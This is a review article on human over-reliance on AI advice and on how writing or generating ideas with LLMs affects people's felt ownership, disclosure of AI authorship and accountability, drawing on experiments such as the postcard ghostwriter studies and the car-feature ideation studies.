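# Over-reliance on AI and the loss of human autonomy and creative agency in human-AI teams

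## Reliance, ownership and accountability: what the terms mean and how they are measured

Over-reliance on AI means following AI advice or output that is wrong. The term is used in research on human-AI teams, in which a person and an AI system both shape one result. The AI may be a program that flags suspicious scans for a doctor, or a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and produces text on request, such as the models behind ChatGPT or Claude. Researchers also study whether people who hand ideas, drafts or judgements to an AI still feel that the work is theirs, use their own judgement, and see themselves as answerable for the result. They study errors mostly by counting decisions and ownership mostly by questionnaire, so readers cannot infer one from the other.

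### Whose report is it?

An employee in a city parks department who has to propose a way to reduce litter might ask an LLM for ten ideas, pick the sixth, have the model write it up, change a few sentences and sign the report. The question of whose report it is combines several separate questions.

Her signature establishes only declared authorship, meaning whom a person names as the author. Whether the proposal feels like hers is a matter of psychological ownership, which the management scholars Pierce, Dirks and Kostova define in *Towards a Theory of Psychological Ownership in Organizations* as the state in which a person feels that something, or a piece of it, is "theirs". The feeling does not depend on legal title, and people can have it about immaterial things. The three scholars recount an observation from the 1930s that young children considered a nursery rhyme their own if they had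 heard it first. Declared authorship and psychological ownership can easily differ. In the two studies of *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023), participants did not consider themselves the owners of AI-generated text, yet refrained from publicly naming the AI as its author.

Sense of agency is the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects. The employee may have felt it strongly while choosing among the ten ideas and very little while the text appeared on her screen. Felt responsibility is how far she believes she should answer for the outcome, and it can weaken if the scheme fails and she tells herself that "the model suggested it". Accountability is a requirement, set by an employer, a profession or the law, that someone answer for an outcome, whatever that person believes. If the scheme fails, the head of the parks department will call in whoever signed.

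Autonomy, which means acting on one's own judgement and values, sits close to agency. Ahmed, Alomar and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Interventions*, keep them apart: autonomy is the experience of acting willingly and with one's own endorsement, while agency concerns control over the action. An employee whose manager forbids her to use AI has lost some autonomy and kept all her agency over the sentences. (In experiments, autonomy usually comes down to a questionnaire score.)

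It also matters that her work was model-led, meaning the AI developed the idea and she reviewed it. In human-led work, she would have developed the idea while the AI prompted or questioned her. Researchers draw a similar line between passive use, in which people take AI output largely unchanged, and collaborative use, in which they work on their own ideas with the AI. For judgement tasks, researchers use "cognitive offloading" to mean handing a limited mental task to a tool while still directing the reasoning, as with a calculator. Shaw and Nave coined "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Some studies also measure creative self-efficacy, people's confidence in their ability to produce new ideas, which could suffer even when the ideas themselves are good.

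### Three sources of ownership, and what delegation does to them

People come to feel that a thing is theirs by controlling it, knowing it intimately and investing themselves in it, according to the theory of Pierce and his co-authors, as summarised in *Exploring the Concept, Antecedents, and Consequences of Environmental Psychological Ownership*. Delegating work to AI can weaken all three.

Writers have less control when the software determines what enters the text. In earlier experiments reviewed in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025), writers felt more ownership when they worked AI suggestions into a text by hand than when the system inserted them automatically, and more when the AI acted as an editor than when it acted as the writer. At work, control also includes taking part in decisions, an example given in *When depression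 threatens retention*, a study of healthcare workers. The parks employee still made the decision, but she chose from options she had not written.

People almost by definition invest less in work they delegate, since saving effort is a main reason to delegate. *Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026) measured mental load and psychological ownership in 176 participants. With AI suggestions, reported mental load fell by about 0.9 points, and psychological ownership fell by 0.85 to 1.0 points on a seven-point scale. However, the unassisted task was an email and the assisted ones were a proposal and a cover letter, so part of the drop may reflect the kind of text.

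Intimate knowledge is harder to observe. Someone who drafts a proposal learns which alternatives failed and where each figure came from, but may not learn this from reading a finished one. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports both lower retention and reduced ownership, which fits this account but does not show that forgetting reduced ownership.

An employee who writes a long brief, rejects four drafts and checks the figures has still put in effort and learned the material, even if the model generated every word. But such effort does not reliably restore a sense of ownership. Ahmed and colleagues had an AI build small apps to help people change a habit, and let a randomly chosen group of their 300 participants revise the result. The chance to revise had no detectable effect, and people who revised more reported lower ownership. Dissatisfied users probably revise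 more, so revising may not have caused the lower ownership. Participants also had trouble putting the changes they wanted into prompts, and people may not feel that time spent struggling with a tool is time invested in the work.

### What the questionnaires ask

Researchers measure ownership by asking people how far they agree with statements. A typical item, from *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026), is "I feel like I am the author of the text", rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The same scale includes "I am the main contributor to the content of the resulting text" and "I am totally accountable for the text", so averaging the items can hide the difference between feeling like the author and feeling accountable. An employee who feels no authorship but fully accepts that she must answer for the report would score somewhere in the middle, as would someone who feels lukewarm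 about every item.

Other scales divide these concepts differently. *The New Social Image* (2026), a workplace study, uses an established ownership questionnaire in which accountability, understood as a "sense of duty and responsibility", is one component of ownership. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026) includes responsibility for the text in a seven-item scale of control, and adds sliders from +100 ("Me") to −100 ("AI") for questions such as "To whom should this text belong?". This question concerns what people think is fair, which is not quite the feeling that Pierce and his co-authors had in mind. All of these items measure felt responsibility at most, so the parks employee could strongly disagree with the accountability item and still lose her job over the report.

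### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Researchers measure reliance by people's behaviour. Trust is an attitude, and a person can have one without the other. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. In the broad definition, over-reliance is following wrong advice and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. Researchers measure them as the share of wrong advice that a person follows and the share of right advice that the person rejects.

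Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Ana follows 15 of the 20 wrong answers and rejects 16 of the 80 right ones, while Ben follows all 100.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers followed, of 20 | 15 | 20 |
| Over-reliance | 75% | 100% |
| Right answers rejected, of 80 | 16 | 0 |
| Under-reliance | 20% | 0% |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 69 | 80 |

Ana's score of 69 comes from the 64 right answers she accepted and the 5 wrong ones she overturned. Ben over-relies as much as anyone can and still scores 11 points higher. Over-reliance and poor results are therefore different things, and a study that reports only one of them does not establish the other.

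Ana's rate is high but plausible. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode only 40.0% of wrong AI advice when it came without explanations and 37.7% when it came with them, so they followed roughly 60% of it in both cases.

Ana's main problem is that she can barely tell good advice from bad, since she follows 80% of the right answers and 75% of the wrong ones. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) shows how to calculate the number of correct decisions possible at a given level of reliance. If Ana had chosen which 79 answers to follow at random, she could have expected about 67 correct decisions, compared with 99 if she had chosen perfectly. The paper also describes over-reliance as following the AI more often than it is right. By that definition Ana does not over-rely, because she follows 79 answers and the AI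 is right 80 times. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) also separates how often people follow an AI from how well they tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

Ben can never score higher than 80, the AI's own score, because he accepts all of its errors. But the room for improving on the AI narrows as it gets better. The formulas of Schoeffer and colleagues imply that a person must accept more than 60 answers in 100 to have any chance of beating an AI that is right 80% of the time, and more than 80 if the AI is right 90% of the time. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) raises the question of whether an AI that performs at a superhuman level should operate on its own.

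A narrower definition distinguishes people whom the AI misled from people who would have been wrong anyway, which the broad one does not. Suppose Ana had already settled on the same wrong answer as the AI in 9 of her 15 bad cases, so the AI changed her mind in only 6. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have participants answer first, then show them the advice and let them revise. Under this definition, over-reliance means only switching from a right answer to a wrong one, and under-reliance means keeping a wrong answer despite right advice. Cases of initial agreement are excluded because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement, as von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) explain in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*. This leaves 11 cases in which Ana was initially right and the AI was wrong. She switched in 6 and kept her answer in 5, so her over-reliance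 falls from 75% to 55%, although her final answers are the same.

Researchers do not agree on which view to take. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments, of which ten take the broad view and ten the narrower one. The paper's appendix gives a formula that counts only switches from right to wrong but divides them by all cases of initial disagreement, which would make Ana's figure even lower.

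Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice has drawbacks. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that much real work includes no independent first answer. People may cling to a guess once they have made it. The procedure also resembles cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes people think before they see or accept AI advice, so it may reduce the over-reliance that the experimenter wants to measure.

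Schemmer and colleagues tried their measure on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person saw 16 reviews, selected so that the AI was wrong on half. Without explanations, participants kept a correct first answer 72% of the time when the AI's advice was wrong, but switched from a wrong first answer only 30% of the time when the advice was right, so under-reliance was the larger problem. When the interface highlighted the words behind the AI's verdict, the rate of correct switching rose to 39% (a borderline result, p = 0.05), and the rate of keeping correct answers hardly changed. Even so, people with AI advice did not score significantly better than they had alone.

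This research often uses effect sizes, which measure how large a difference is. The usual one, Cohen's d, is the difference between two group averages in standard deviations. A d of 0.2 usually counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. In the hotel-review experiment, average trust in the AI was 4.45 without explanations and 4.40 with them, with a standard deviation of almost 1.2, so the difference was negligible (d of about 0.04).

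Mediation analysis tests whether a treatment changes an outcome by first changing something else, for example whether explanations raise trust, which then changes reliance. The link from trust to reliance is the weak point, because experimenters usually assign only the explanations at random and measure trust, so some other trait could affect both trust and reliance.

### From automation to generative AI

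The vocabulary is older than LLMs. In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished misuse of automation (relying on it too much) from disuse (neglecting it where it would help). In 2004 John Lee and Katrina See treated both as inappropriate reliance and argued that people's trust should match what a system can do. According to Schemmer and colleagues, some later researchers in this tradition judged reliance purely by its results. If the automation is right 99% of the time and the operator 50%, they reasoned, the operator should always follow the automation. By that standard, Ben behaves sensibly as long as he would score below 80 on his own. Schemmer and colleagues set a stricter standard, that the person and AI together outperform either one alone, and neither Ben nor Ana meets it.

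Which standard is reasonable depends on whether the AI's mistakes follow a pattern that a person could detect. Case-by-case judgement helps only if they do. Otherwise, the best anyone can do is to follow whichever is right more often, the person or the AI.

People can also rely on an AI without reading its advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) distinguish adoption, accepting an output after seeing it, from delegation, letting the AI act without seeing its output first. In their trivia tournaments, 23 experienced players could mute AI teammates or let them answer alone on some questions. On others, they could consider the AI's suggestions before deciding. When they saw the suggestions, they under-relied more often (3.9% of opportunities) than they over-relied (1.7%).

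All of these calculations require a known right answer, which tasks done with generative AI often lack. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers developed the measures mostly on classification tasks, where a person accepts or rejects the AI's verdict and the right answer is known. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes the same point about personal and moral advice. One substitute is to ask people whether they would rely on the system again, as *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) does for industrial decision support, but this measures an attitude, which may not match what people do. The parks employee took the sixth of ten ideas and altered it, which is neither accepting nor rejecting, and the seventh may have been better. An experimenter can record how much of the output she used, how judges rate the proposal and whether she feels it is hers, but cannot compute the share of wrong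 advice she followed.

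## Writing with AI: claiming authorship without feeling ownership

The finding that people sign texts they do not feel they own comes from two postcard experiments in 2022. Fiona Draxler, Anna Werner and colleagues ran them with GPT-3, an LLM released before ChatGPT, and reported them in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*.

### The postcard experiments

In the first experiment, 30 people made four postcards to a friend, as if they were visiting New York, and posted them on a blog-style website. Their influence over each card differed: they wrote one themselves, edited an AI draft by changing up to 30 words, chose one of three AI drafts, and received one that they could not change. Everyone had first answered 18 writing prompts and handed over five texts of their own, supposedly so that the model could learn their style. The researchers tuned the model on this writing for half of the group and only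 pretended to for the other half.

For each card, participants answered the question "To whom should this text belong?" by moving a slider between "me" and "AI", and filled in a free-text author field. They usually placed the AI-generated cards on the AI's side. But for each kind of AI-generated card, only six or seven of the 30 participants named the AI as an author, and most of the others gave just their own name.

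The few who credited the AI took some account of their own contribution. They always listed the AI alongside a person on the card they edited, but six of the seven listed it alone on the card they could not change.

The paper's abstract states that more influence over the text increased people's sense of ownership, but the results support this only indirectly. Ownership did not differ significantly between editing, choosing and receiving a card. However, participants felt more in control when they could edit, and those who felt more in control reported somewhat more ownership. Tuning the model to a person's style made no detectable difference to ownership, although with 15 people in each group the study could have detected only a large one.

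The main result should be interpreted with care because the slider question is partly about fairness. People may also have read the author field as asking who was sending the card, and entered their names as they would sign a shop-bought birthday card, without claiming to have written the text.

The second experiment dealt with some of this. Each of its 96 participants received two finished postcards, one supposedly written by an AI and the other supposedly by a human ghostwriter called Sasha, though GPT-3 had written both. This time participants picked the author from a menu that included "AI", "GPT-3", "Human", "Sasha" and their own name.

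| | Card credited to an AI | Card credited to Sasha |
|---|---|---|
| Named the ghostwriter as an author | 71 of 96 (74%) | 79 of 96 (82%) |
| Thought that naming should be mandatory | 59 of 96 (61%) | 63 of 96 (66%) |

Participants also claimed slightly more ownership of the card when they believed an AI had written it (d = 0.21). Draxler and colleagues conclude that people exploit an AI ghostwriter more readily than a human one. The evidence for this is thin. They report the difference between 71 and 79 as highly significant, but their test statistic does not fit the counts. A McNemar test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no answers, can give a statistic of at most 8 when the totals differ by eight people, and the paper reports 31.92.

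The difference between the two experiments is much larger. Among people who received a finished card, 23% named the AI in the experiment with an open field and 74% in the one with a menu. The menu reminded them that an AI could count as an author, and the comparison with Sasha may have done so too. How often people leave the AI out therefore seems to depend heavily on how the question is presented. It depended much less on felt ownership, which had a correlation of only 0.24 with naming the AI in the second experiment.

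The split also appears outside postcard writing. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* cites an earlier study by Wasi and colleagues, whose participants were willing to claim authorship of content they did not feel they owned. They felt less ownership of AI-assisted poems than of AI-assisted emails, so the sense of ownership may weaken most when people expect a text to express something of themselves.

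### Do longer prompts work through effort, control or content?

People normally tell the model what to write, but Draxler's participants could not. Joshi and Vogel (2024), in *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, tested how much ownership people recover by giving fuller instructions. They had 31 people each produce four stories of 150 to 200 words, each about three given nouns. For three stories, participants wrote a prompt of a set length and GPT-3.5 wrote the story. They wrote the other story themselves. The ownership score averages the answers to four questions about personal ownership, responsibility, personal connection and emotional connection.

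| | 3-word prompt | 50–100 words | 150–200 words | Own story, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership (1–7) | 1.80 | 3.90 | 4.57 | 6.29 |
| Reported effort (1–7) | 1.39 | 3.39 | 3.94 | 4.35 |
| Minutes spent | 5.3 | 3.9 | 8.4 | 9.5 |
| Similarity of prompt to story (0–1) | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 1 |

Lengthening the prompt from three words to at least 50 raised ownership by about two points, but the next hundred words added less than one. Writing the longest prompt took almost as long as writing the story itself, and still left ownership 1.7 points lower.

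A second experiment, with 34 new people, required them to write more. Ownership scores were 4.69, 4.70 and 4.54 with minimums of 150, 175 and 200 words, compared with 6.19 for a story written alone. Ownership remained lower even at the 200-word minimum, which was at least as long as the finished story could be.

Longer prompts could raise ownership because they take more effort, give people more control over the result, or bring more of the writer's own material into the story. The first experiment fits all three explanations, since effort, prompt length and the prompt's similarity to the finished story all rose together and all correlated strongly with ownership. But it shows that effort alone is not enough. People rated writing the 150-word prompt about as demanding as writing the story themselves, with no significant difference in effort or mental demand, yet they felt much less ownership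 when they wrote the prompt.

Control and content are harder to separate, because a prompt gives people control mainly by putting their content into the story. One participant reported feeling more ownership with longer prompts because "I could influence what was on display". The plateau also fits this explanation, since lengthening prompts beyond 150 words did not make the stories resemble the prompts more closely.

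Joshi and Vogel's follow-up, *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, gives effort a larger role. Few people will accept a compulsory word count outside a laboratory, so the two researchers made short prompts tiresome to submit instead. In one version, users had to hold down the submit button for up to 60 seconds. In the other, they had to move a slider up and down as many as 225 times. The more they wrote, the less they had to wait or pump, and at 150 words they could submit at once. (The 2024 paper had already shown, with 156 people, that a button of this kind roughly doubles prompt length, but did not test its effect on ownership.)

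With 29 participants, the median prompt grew from 15 words to 35 with the button and 49 with the slider. Median ownership, now on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 28 to 41 with the button and 47.5 with the slider. Ownership correlated weakly with prompt length (0.28) and more strongly with mental demand (0.50). One participant who had to move a slider felt a slightly deeper connection to the story because "I sort of had to work for it".

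In a further experiment with 30 people, an AI also suggested ways to expand the prompt, phrased as questions, whenever the writer paused. With the button or the slider, the median prompt grew to about 150 words, over 100 more than without suggestions, but writers did not feel significantly more ownership than the earlier group. This counts against the idea that length alone increases ownership. It is weaker evidence that the suggestions have no effect on ownership, because with about 30 people in each group, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate gain.

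The follow-up has a more serious weakness because everyone used the ordinary interface first. Participants had already written one story prompt before they tried the button and the slider, and may have come to like the task more. They also rated their own mental demand, and those who cared more about their story may have both thought harder and felt more ownership.

The feeling of ownership may have more than one source. Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor (2025), in *Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'*, interviewed 18 writers who had tried AI co-writing tools and found that they described three kinds of ownership: of the style, of the concept, and of a text through the effort put into it. A writer who gives a long prompt contributes concept and effort, but the model still writes most of the sentences. That could explain why ownership levels off well below what people feel for a story they write themselves,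 though no experiment here varied style on its own.

Ownership may also affect what people do later. *Optimized but Unowned* (2026), a study of personal goals, reports that people felt less ownership of goals an LLM had written for them, and that ownership predicted whether they began to act on a goal. However, the participants knew that an AI had written the goals, and knowing this may itself have lowered their ratings.

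### Everyday tasks that felt owned, and tasks that did not

Nobody chose to write the stories about three random nouns, so Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026), in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, asked people about their own recent uses of AI. In an online survey in August 2026, respondents described one AI-assisted task whose result felt very much like theirs and one whose result did not.

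Respondents mostly attributed the difference to who had led the process. They felt ownership of work when they had made the decisions, gone back and forth with the model or rewritten its output, but not when they had only approved what the AI proposed. "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge," one wrote. Some found bad output useful because rejecting it showed them what they wanted.

Voice and understanding also affected people's sense of ownership. Several people disowned emails that sounded nothing like them, and one respondent who did not understand much of an AI-written codebase did not feel responsible for it. That response matches the theory that people come to feel they own what they know intimately.

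The survey suggests that AI does not simply take ownership away, since people felt more ownership of the work they were less sure they could have done alone. Asked whether they could have done the task without AI, 42% answered "definitely yes" for the task they owned and 63% for the task they did not. Two respondents who could not draw used AI to illustrate the children's books or graphic novels they had long wanted to make, and one described the result as "truly honoring my younger self".

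In such cases the person supplied the vision and the AI did what a hired illustrator would have done. The tasks people felt no ownership of were more often routine emails, lookups and formatting, which they could easily have done themselves but preferred to hand over. So people can leave much of the execution to AI and still feel that the work is theirs, at least when the project mattered to them from the start.

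The survey is hard to interpret mainly because people choose how to use AI according to how much they care, and may merely approve an email because they never wanted to own it. The association between approving and disowning would then be weak evidence that approving reduces ownership. When Ahmed and colleagues randomly assigned people the chance to revise, it made no detectable difference.

The survey's wording may also have led many respondents to name direction and independence as what made the difference. Before describing each task, they read an instruction to think about "how much you shaped the task direction" and how independently they had worked.

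The sample was small and unusual. Of the 117 people who began the survey, 64 described at least one task, 49 described both and 52 finished. Wei and colleagues recruited through university mailing lists, professional networks and social media, and the respondents were mostly white, highly educated Americans. About two thirds of those who reported how often they used AI used it many times a day. They may be better than most people at directing a model, and keener to see themselves as directing it. The survey also asked everyone for one task of each kind, so it cannot show which kind is more common. Wei and colleagues present the survey as a source of hypotheses, and it is best read that way.

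### Why people sign what does not feel theirs

Many people do not think a byline has to reflect a feeling of ownership. In the first postcard experiment, 17 of the 30 participants thought marking AI-assisted text should not be mandatory. One called the AI "really just a tool to say what the writer wants to say", and participants in the second experiment compared it to Word or Google Docs. Others pointed out that human ghostwriters often go unnamed. If an author is whoever can take responsibility for a text, a person may properly sign a text that someone or something else composed.

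People also expect others to react badly if they disclose that they used AI. One postcard writer thought that friends would be offended by the lack of effort. Respondents in the everyday-tasks survey feared that a simple "made with AI" label would hide their own contribution and lead others to conclude that they had done no work. Many preferred to explain what the AI had done, which such a label does not allow.

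These fears have some basis. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (Fang, Wen and Lee, 2026) reviews research that found people tend to rate content with an AI label as less valuable, authentic and trustworthy.

Disclosure depends on both the audience and the work. Some survey respondents would tell colleagues but not clients, and one worked for a company that encourages AI use. A respondent who felt an AI had helped clarify their thinking was still wary of admitting it: "Not that I'm not proud, but there is a stigma." This respondent hid the AI despite being proud of the work, unlike the typical postcard writer, who hid it but felt little ownership.

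Readers and writers also disagree about when writers need to disclose AI use. Fang and colleagues gave each of 727 people one short scenario about AI-assisted writing, told from either the reader's or the writer's side, and asked whether disclosure was necessary. People given the writer's side had about 80% lower odds of saying yes than those given the reader's.

That figure applies to scenarios in which the writer gave little guidance and let the AI lead. When the writer steered the AI towards a clear plan, readers were much more relaxed about disclosure but writers were not, and the study's regression coefficients imply that the gap between them nearly disappears. Readers and writers thus disagree most about text written with the AI in the lead, which survey respondents also tended not to regard as their own. Feeling little ownership of a text evidently does not make people feel obliged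 to mention the AI.

Effort had no detectable effect on the answers, although it seems to matter for ownership. A writer who has worked hard on a prompt may feel that the text is hers, while readers may still want to know about the AI. The scenarios were hypothetical, and people may judge differently when they have to put their own name on something.

Some people don't credit the AI because they have forgotten that it helped. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) had 184 people come up with 40 short ideas each, for problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, and then write a sentence about each idea. A chatbot helped with half of the ideas and half of the sentences. About a week later, participants saw the sentences again and had to say where each idea and its wording came from.

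| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea's source |
|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 92.4% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% |
| Own | AI | 64.0% |
| AI | Own | 37.7% |

When people had written up an AI's idea in their own words, they correctly identified whose idea it was less than half the time, usually crediting themselves. They were almost as confident in these answers (80 out of 100 on average) as when all the work was their own (85). The test showed them only the sentence, and many said they had judged by its style. They probably recognised their own phrasing and assumed the idea was theirs too.

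Forgetting cannot explain how people signed the postcards, because they did so as soon as they had made them. It matters more under the rules of journals and courts, which may ask authors to declare their use of AI months later. But the ideas in the memory experiment were only a few words long and came in batches of 40, and people may well remember more about the origins of work they care about.

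## Who develops the idea, and when the AI joins in

In most of the writing experiments, the person supplied an idea, however brief, and the model turned it into text. Many people bring in an LLM earlier, while they are still working out the idea. Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, tested how dividing that work between person and model affects the idea and the person's feeling of owning it. They ran two experiments with 1,126 people in total and preregistered both, filing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting any data.

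### Five ways to arrive at one idea

In the first experiment, 486 participants from the UK had to invent a new use for existing car features such as cameras, sensors, screens or speakers. The task is a version of the Alternative Uses Test, a standard creativity test in which people think of new uses for an object such as a brick. Maier and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of five conditions, four of which used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025.

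In question mode, the participant first wrote an idea unaided. The chatbot replied with a fact about the car feature involved and asked how that fact could inspire a new version, which the participant then wrote. Next, the chatbot offered an analogy from another field, and the participant wrote a third idea. The participant then chose one of the three and answered further questions about it, such as who would use it or what problem it would solve. One person first proposed using car cameras for video calls. When the chatbot mentioned that such cameras can work in low light and infrared, the person turned the idea into a system for detecting threats.

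Suggestion mode also began with the participant's own idea, but the chatbot offered suggestions instead of questions. It wrote three, of 40 to 60 words, for making the idea more novel and, after the participant revised it, three more for making it more useful. In model-led mode, the participant typed an idea of at most ten words, and the model rewrote it as a finished proposal of up to 40 words. Participants given the ordinary chatbot could talk to GPT-4.1 however they liked and paste in what it wrote. The remaining participants had no AI. Everyone could edit the idea before submitting it.

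Four people with experience in a large carmaker's innovation department rated each idea's originality and usefulness from 1 to 7, and the quality score is the average of their ratings. To measure diversity, the researchers used a language model to convert each idea into a list of numbers representing its meaning (an embedding). They then calculated the embedding's distance from the average of the other ideas in the same condition, so ideas unlike the rest score higher. For ownership, participants rated five statements from 1 to 7, such as "I feel like I am the creator of the idea", and the score is the average. Two of the five statements concern accountability and responsibility. Workload is the average of two slider ratings, one for mental demand and one for effort.

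| | Ownership (1–7) | Quality (1–7) | Diversity | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 6.11 | 2.68 | 0.343 | 57 |
| Question mode | 5.71 | 2.96 | 0.379 | 60 |
| Suggestion mode | 5.24 | 2.78 | 0.333 | 58 |
| Model-led mode | 5.03 | 3.11 | 0.309 | 41 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 4.99 | 2.70 | 0.378 | 50 |

Model-led mode produced the best ideas with the least work. Its ideas scored 0.55 standard deviations higher in quality than those of people without AI, compared with 0.36 for question mode. Suggestion mode and the ordinary chatbot brought no detectable improvement. The experts rated every group's ideas poorly, with every average well below the middle of the scale.

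Question mode scored higher on ownership than both model-led mode (d = 0.57) and the ordinary chatbot (d = 0.60). Suggestion mode did not score significantly higher than either, although Maier and colleagues had expected it to and had classed it, like question mode, as human-led.

The researchers coded 20 conversations in each of three modes to see what people had done. In model-led mode, 90% of these participants simply accepted the rewrite. In suggestion mode, 25% added nothing and another 55% added only details that the chatbot had already supplied. In question mode, 60% developed the idea substantially with details of their own, and 40% went on to an incrementally new idea.

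The experiment's design produces part of this contrast. Participants can't get through question mode without typing answers, whereas model-led mode gives them a finished idea and no reward for improving it. The 90% figure therefore comes from a setting where accepting is the easiest option and little is at stake. People might not accept a rewrite of an idea they cared about.

### Why effort does not explain the difference

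Question mode was about as demanding as working alone and much more demanding than model-led mode (d = 0.86). This effort alone does not explain the higher ownership, even if people value what they have worked for. People in suggestion mode reported almost the same workload as those in question mode but scored about half a point lower on ownership. Across all participants, workload explained less than 3% of the variation in ownership. Joshi and Vogel had also found, using long story prompts, that effort alone is not enough.

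A better explanation is that people in question mode had to put each new step into their own words, while people in suggestion mode could either revise or paste the chatbot's text. One published submission from suggestion mode proposes using car proximity sensors to detect falls by elderly people, then adds wearable devices, a wireless kit for rental homes and adjustable "comfort zones", all in fluent prose that reads like a product description. Another, with several spelling mistakes, describes a seat cover that doubles as a child's hammock. The first looks largely like the chatbot's work and the second like the participant's, though suggestion mode was meant to keep the human in the lead.

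The coded conversations do not fully support this explanation. People who elaborated more deeply did not report significantly more ownership, either because depth matters little or because 60 conversations are too few to show a modest link.

Users of the ordinary chatbot were free to lead, yet they felt no more ownership than people whose idea the model had rewritten. Many probably asked for ideas straight away because, unlike people in the other AI modes, they did not have to write one first. *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026) found that programmers also spent less time on their own ideas when they had an LLM. Many disliked the result, and one said they "can't be creative when the AI is good enough".

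### Does question mode preserve ownership?

Maier and colleagues conclude that human-led work with AI improves ideas while "preserving diversity and ownership". Their tests support a weaker claim about ownership, that question mode preserves more of it than the other AI modes do. Their hypotheses did not include comparing ownership with that of people who had no AI, and they report no test of this comparison.

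The table allows a rough comparison between question mode and working without AI. Ownership averaged 5.71 (SD 1.08) in question mode and 6.11 (SD 1.03) without AI, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. A simple t-test on these figures gives a p-value of about 0.01, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Compared with working alone, ownership was 1.08 points lower in model-led mode and 0.40 points lower in question mode, so question mode avoided a little over 60% of the loss.

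The remaining loss of 0.4 points may not matter, because it could be an accurate report of having received help. Three of the five statements are about the person's contribution or role as creator, and someone who had help should agree with them a little less than someone who had none. People in question mode also had the highest creative self-efficacy of any group (5.09 out of 7, compared with 4.79 without AI). That difference is small enough to be due to chance, but the scores give no sign that the questions undermined people's confidence.

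The score could also be too high. In question mode, the chatbot also supplies facts and analogies, and its infrared hint contributed much of the idea of turning a video-call camera into a security system. In the memory experiment by Zindulka and colleagues, people who had put an AI's idea into their own words usually credited themselves with it a week later. Question mode encourages people to reword the chatbot's hints in the same way. Some of the ownership it protects may therefore come from underestimating the AI's share, and the questionnaire cannot distinguish this from earned ownership.

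Its users also reported a workload almost 50% higher than in model-led mode. Their ownership scores were 0.68 points higher, but the experts rated their ideas slightly lower, although that last difference may be chance. For a one-off request, many people would reasonably take the rewrite. The extra work may be worthwhile for someone who has to defend an idea in meetings and carry it out, but neither experiment tracked ideas to that stage. Models stronger than GPT-4.1 could shift the balance in either direction, because they would write better proposals and probably ask better questions too.

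### A second experiment with an equal start

The ten-word limit in the first experiment applied only to people in model-led mode, so they contributed less to the idea from the start. Joshi and Vogel had shown that people feel less ownership when their own input is very short, so the limit, rather than the model's lead, could have lowered the score.

The second experiment removed this difference. Its 640 participants had to propose a product that would appeal to university students in the UK and cost less than £40, and every mode that required a first idea limited it to 15 words. The quality ratings came from 320 students, who were potential buyers.

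Maier and colleagues also added an iterative model-led mode, because in the first experiment question mode had several rounds and model-led mode had only one. In the new mode, the model responded to the participant's idea with three complete alternatives. The participant chose and edited one, received two more proposals, and chose again.

| | Quality compared with no AI (d) | Ownership compared with question mode (d) | Diversity compared with question mode (d) |
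|---|---|---|---|
| Question mode | +0.49 | – | – |
| Suggestion mode | +0.04 | about −0.3 | about +0.65 |
| Model-led, one rewrite | +0.50 | −0.49 | −0.39 |
| Model-led, iterative | +0.39 | −1.33 | −0.14 |
| Ordinary chatbot | −0.08 | −1.00 | +0.48 |

(The two approximate figures come from subtracting published effects from one another, since the researchers did not test suggestion mode against question mode.)

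Question mode again led to better ideas than working alone, and this time the improvement was as large as that from a single rewrite. The students' average purchase intent was still low, at 2.51 out of 7 for ideas from question mode and 2.34 for ideas developed without AI.

Ownership was also still higher in question mode than with the single rewrite. The difference was 0.49 standard deviations, compared with 0.57 in the first experiment, so the ten-word limit explains little of it. However, question mode still required participants to write more themselves after the first idea, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of being asked questions.

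People who used the iterative mode made more choices and had more chances to edit than people who received a single rewrite, yet their ownership was more than 0.8 standard deviations lower. This is probably because the single rewrite kept the person's idea and improved its presentation, while the iterative mode offered ideas to replace it. Choosing among a model's proposals seems to give people less ownership than keeping their own idea. This fits the first postcard experiment, where choosing among AI drafts did not detectably raise ownership.

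One of the paper's robustness tables reverses the two model-led results, which would undo this interpretation, but the rows are probably mislabelled. The sample sizes they imply match the opposite conditions, and a separate question supports the main analysis. It asked people who had done more of the creative thinking, on a scale from 0 (the human) to 100 (the AI). People who received a single rewrite gave an average of 40, the same as people in suggestion mode.

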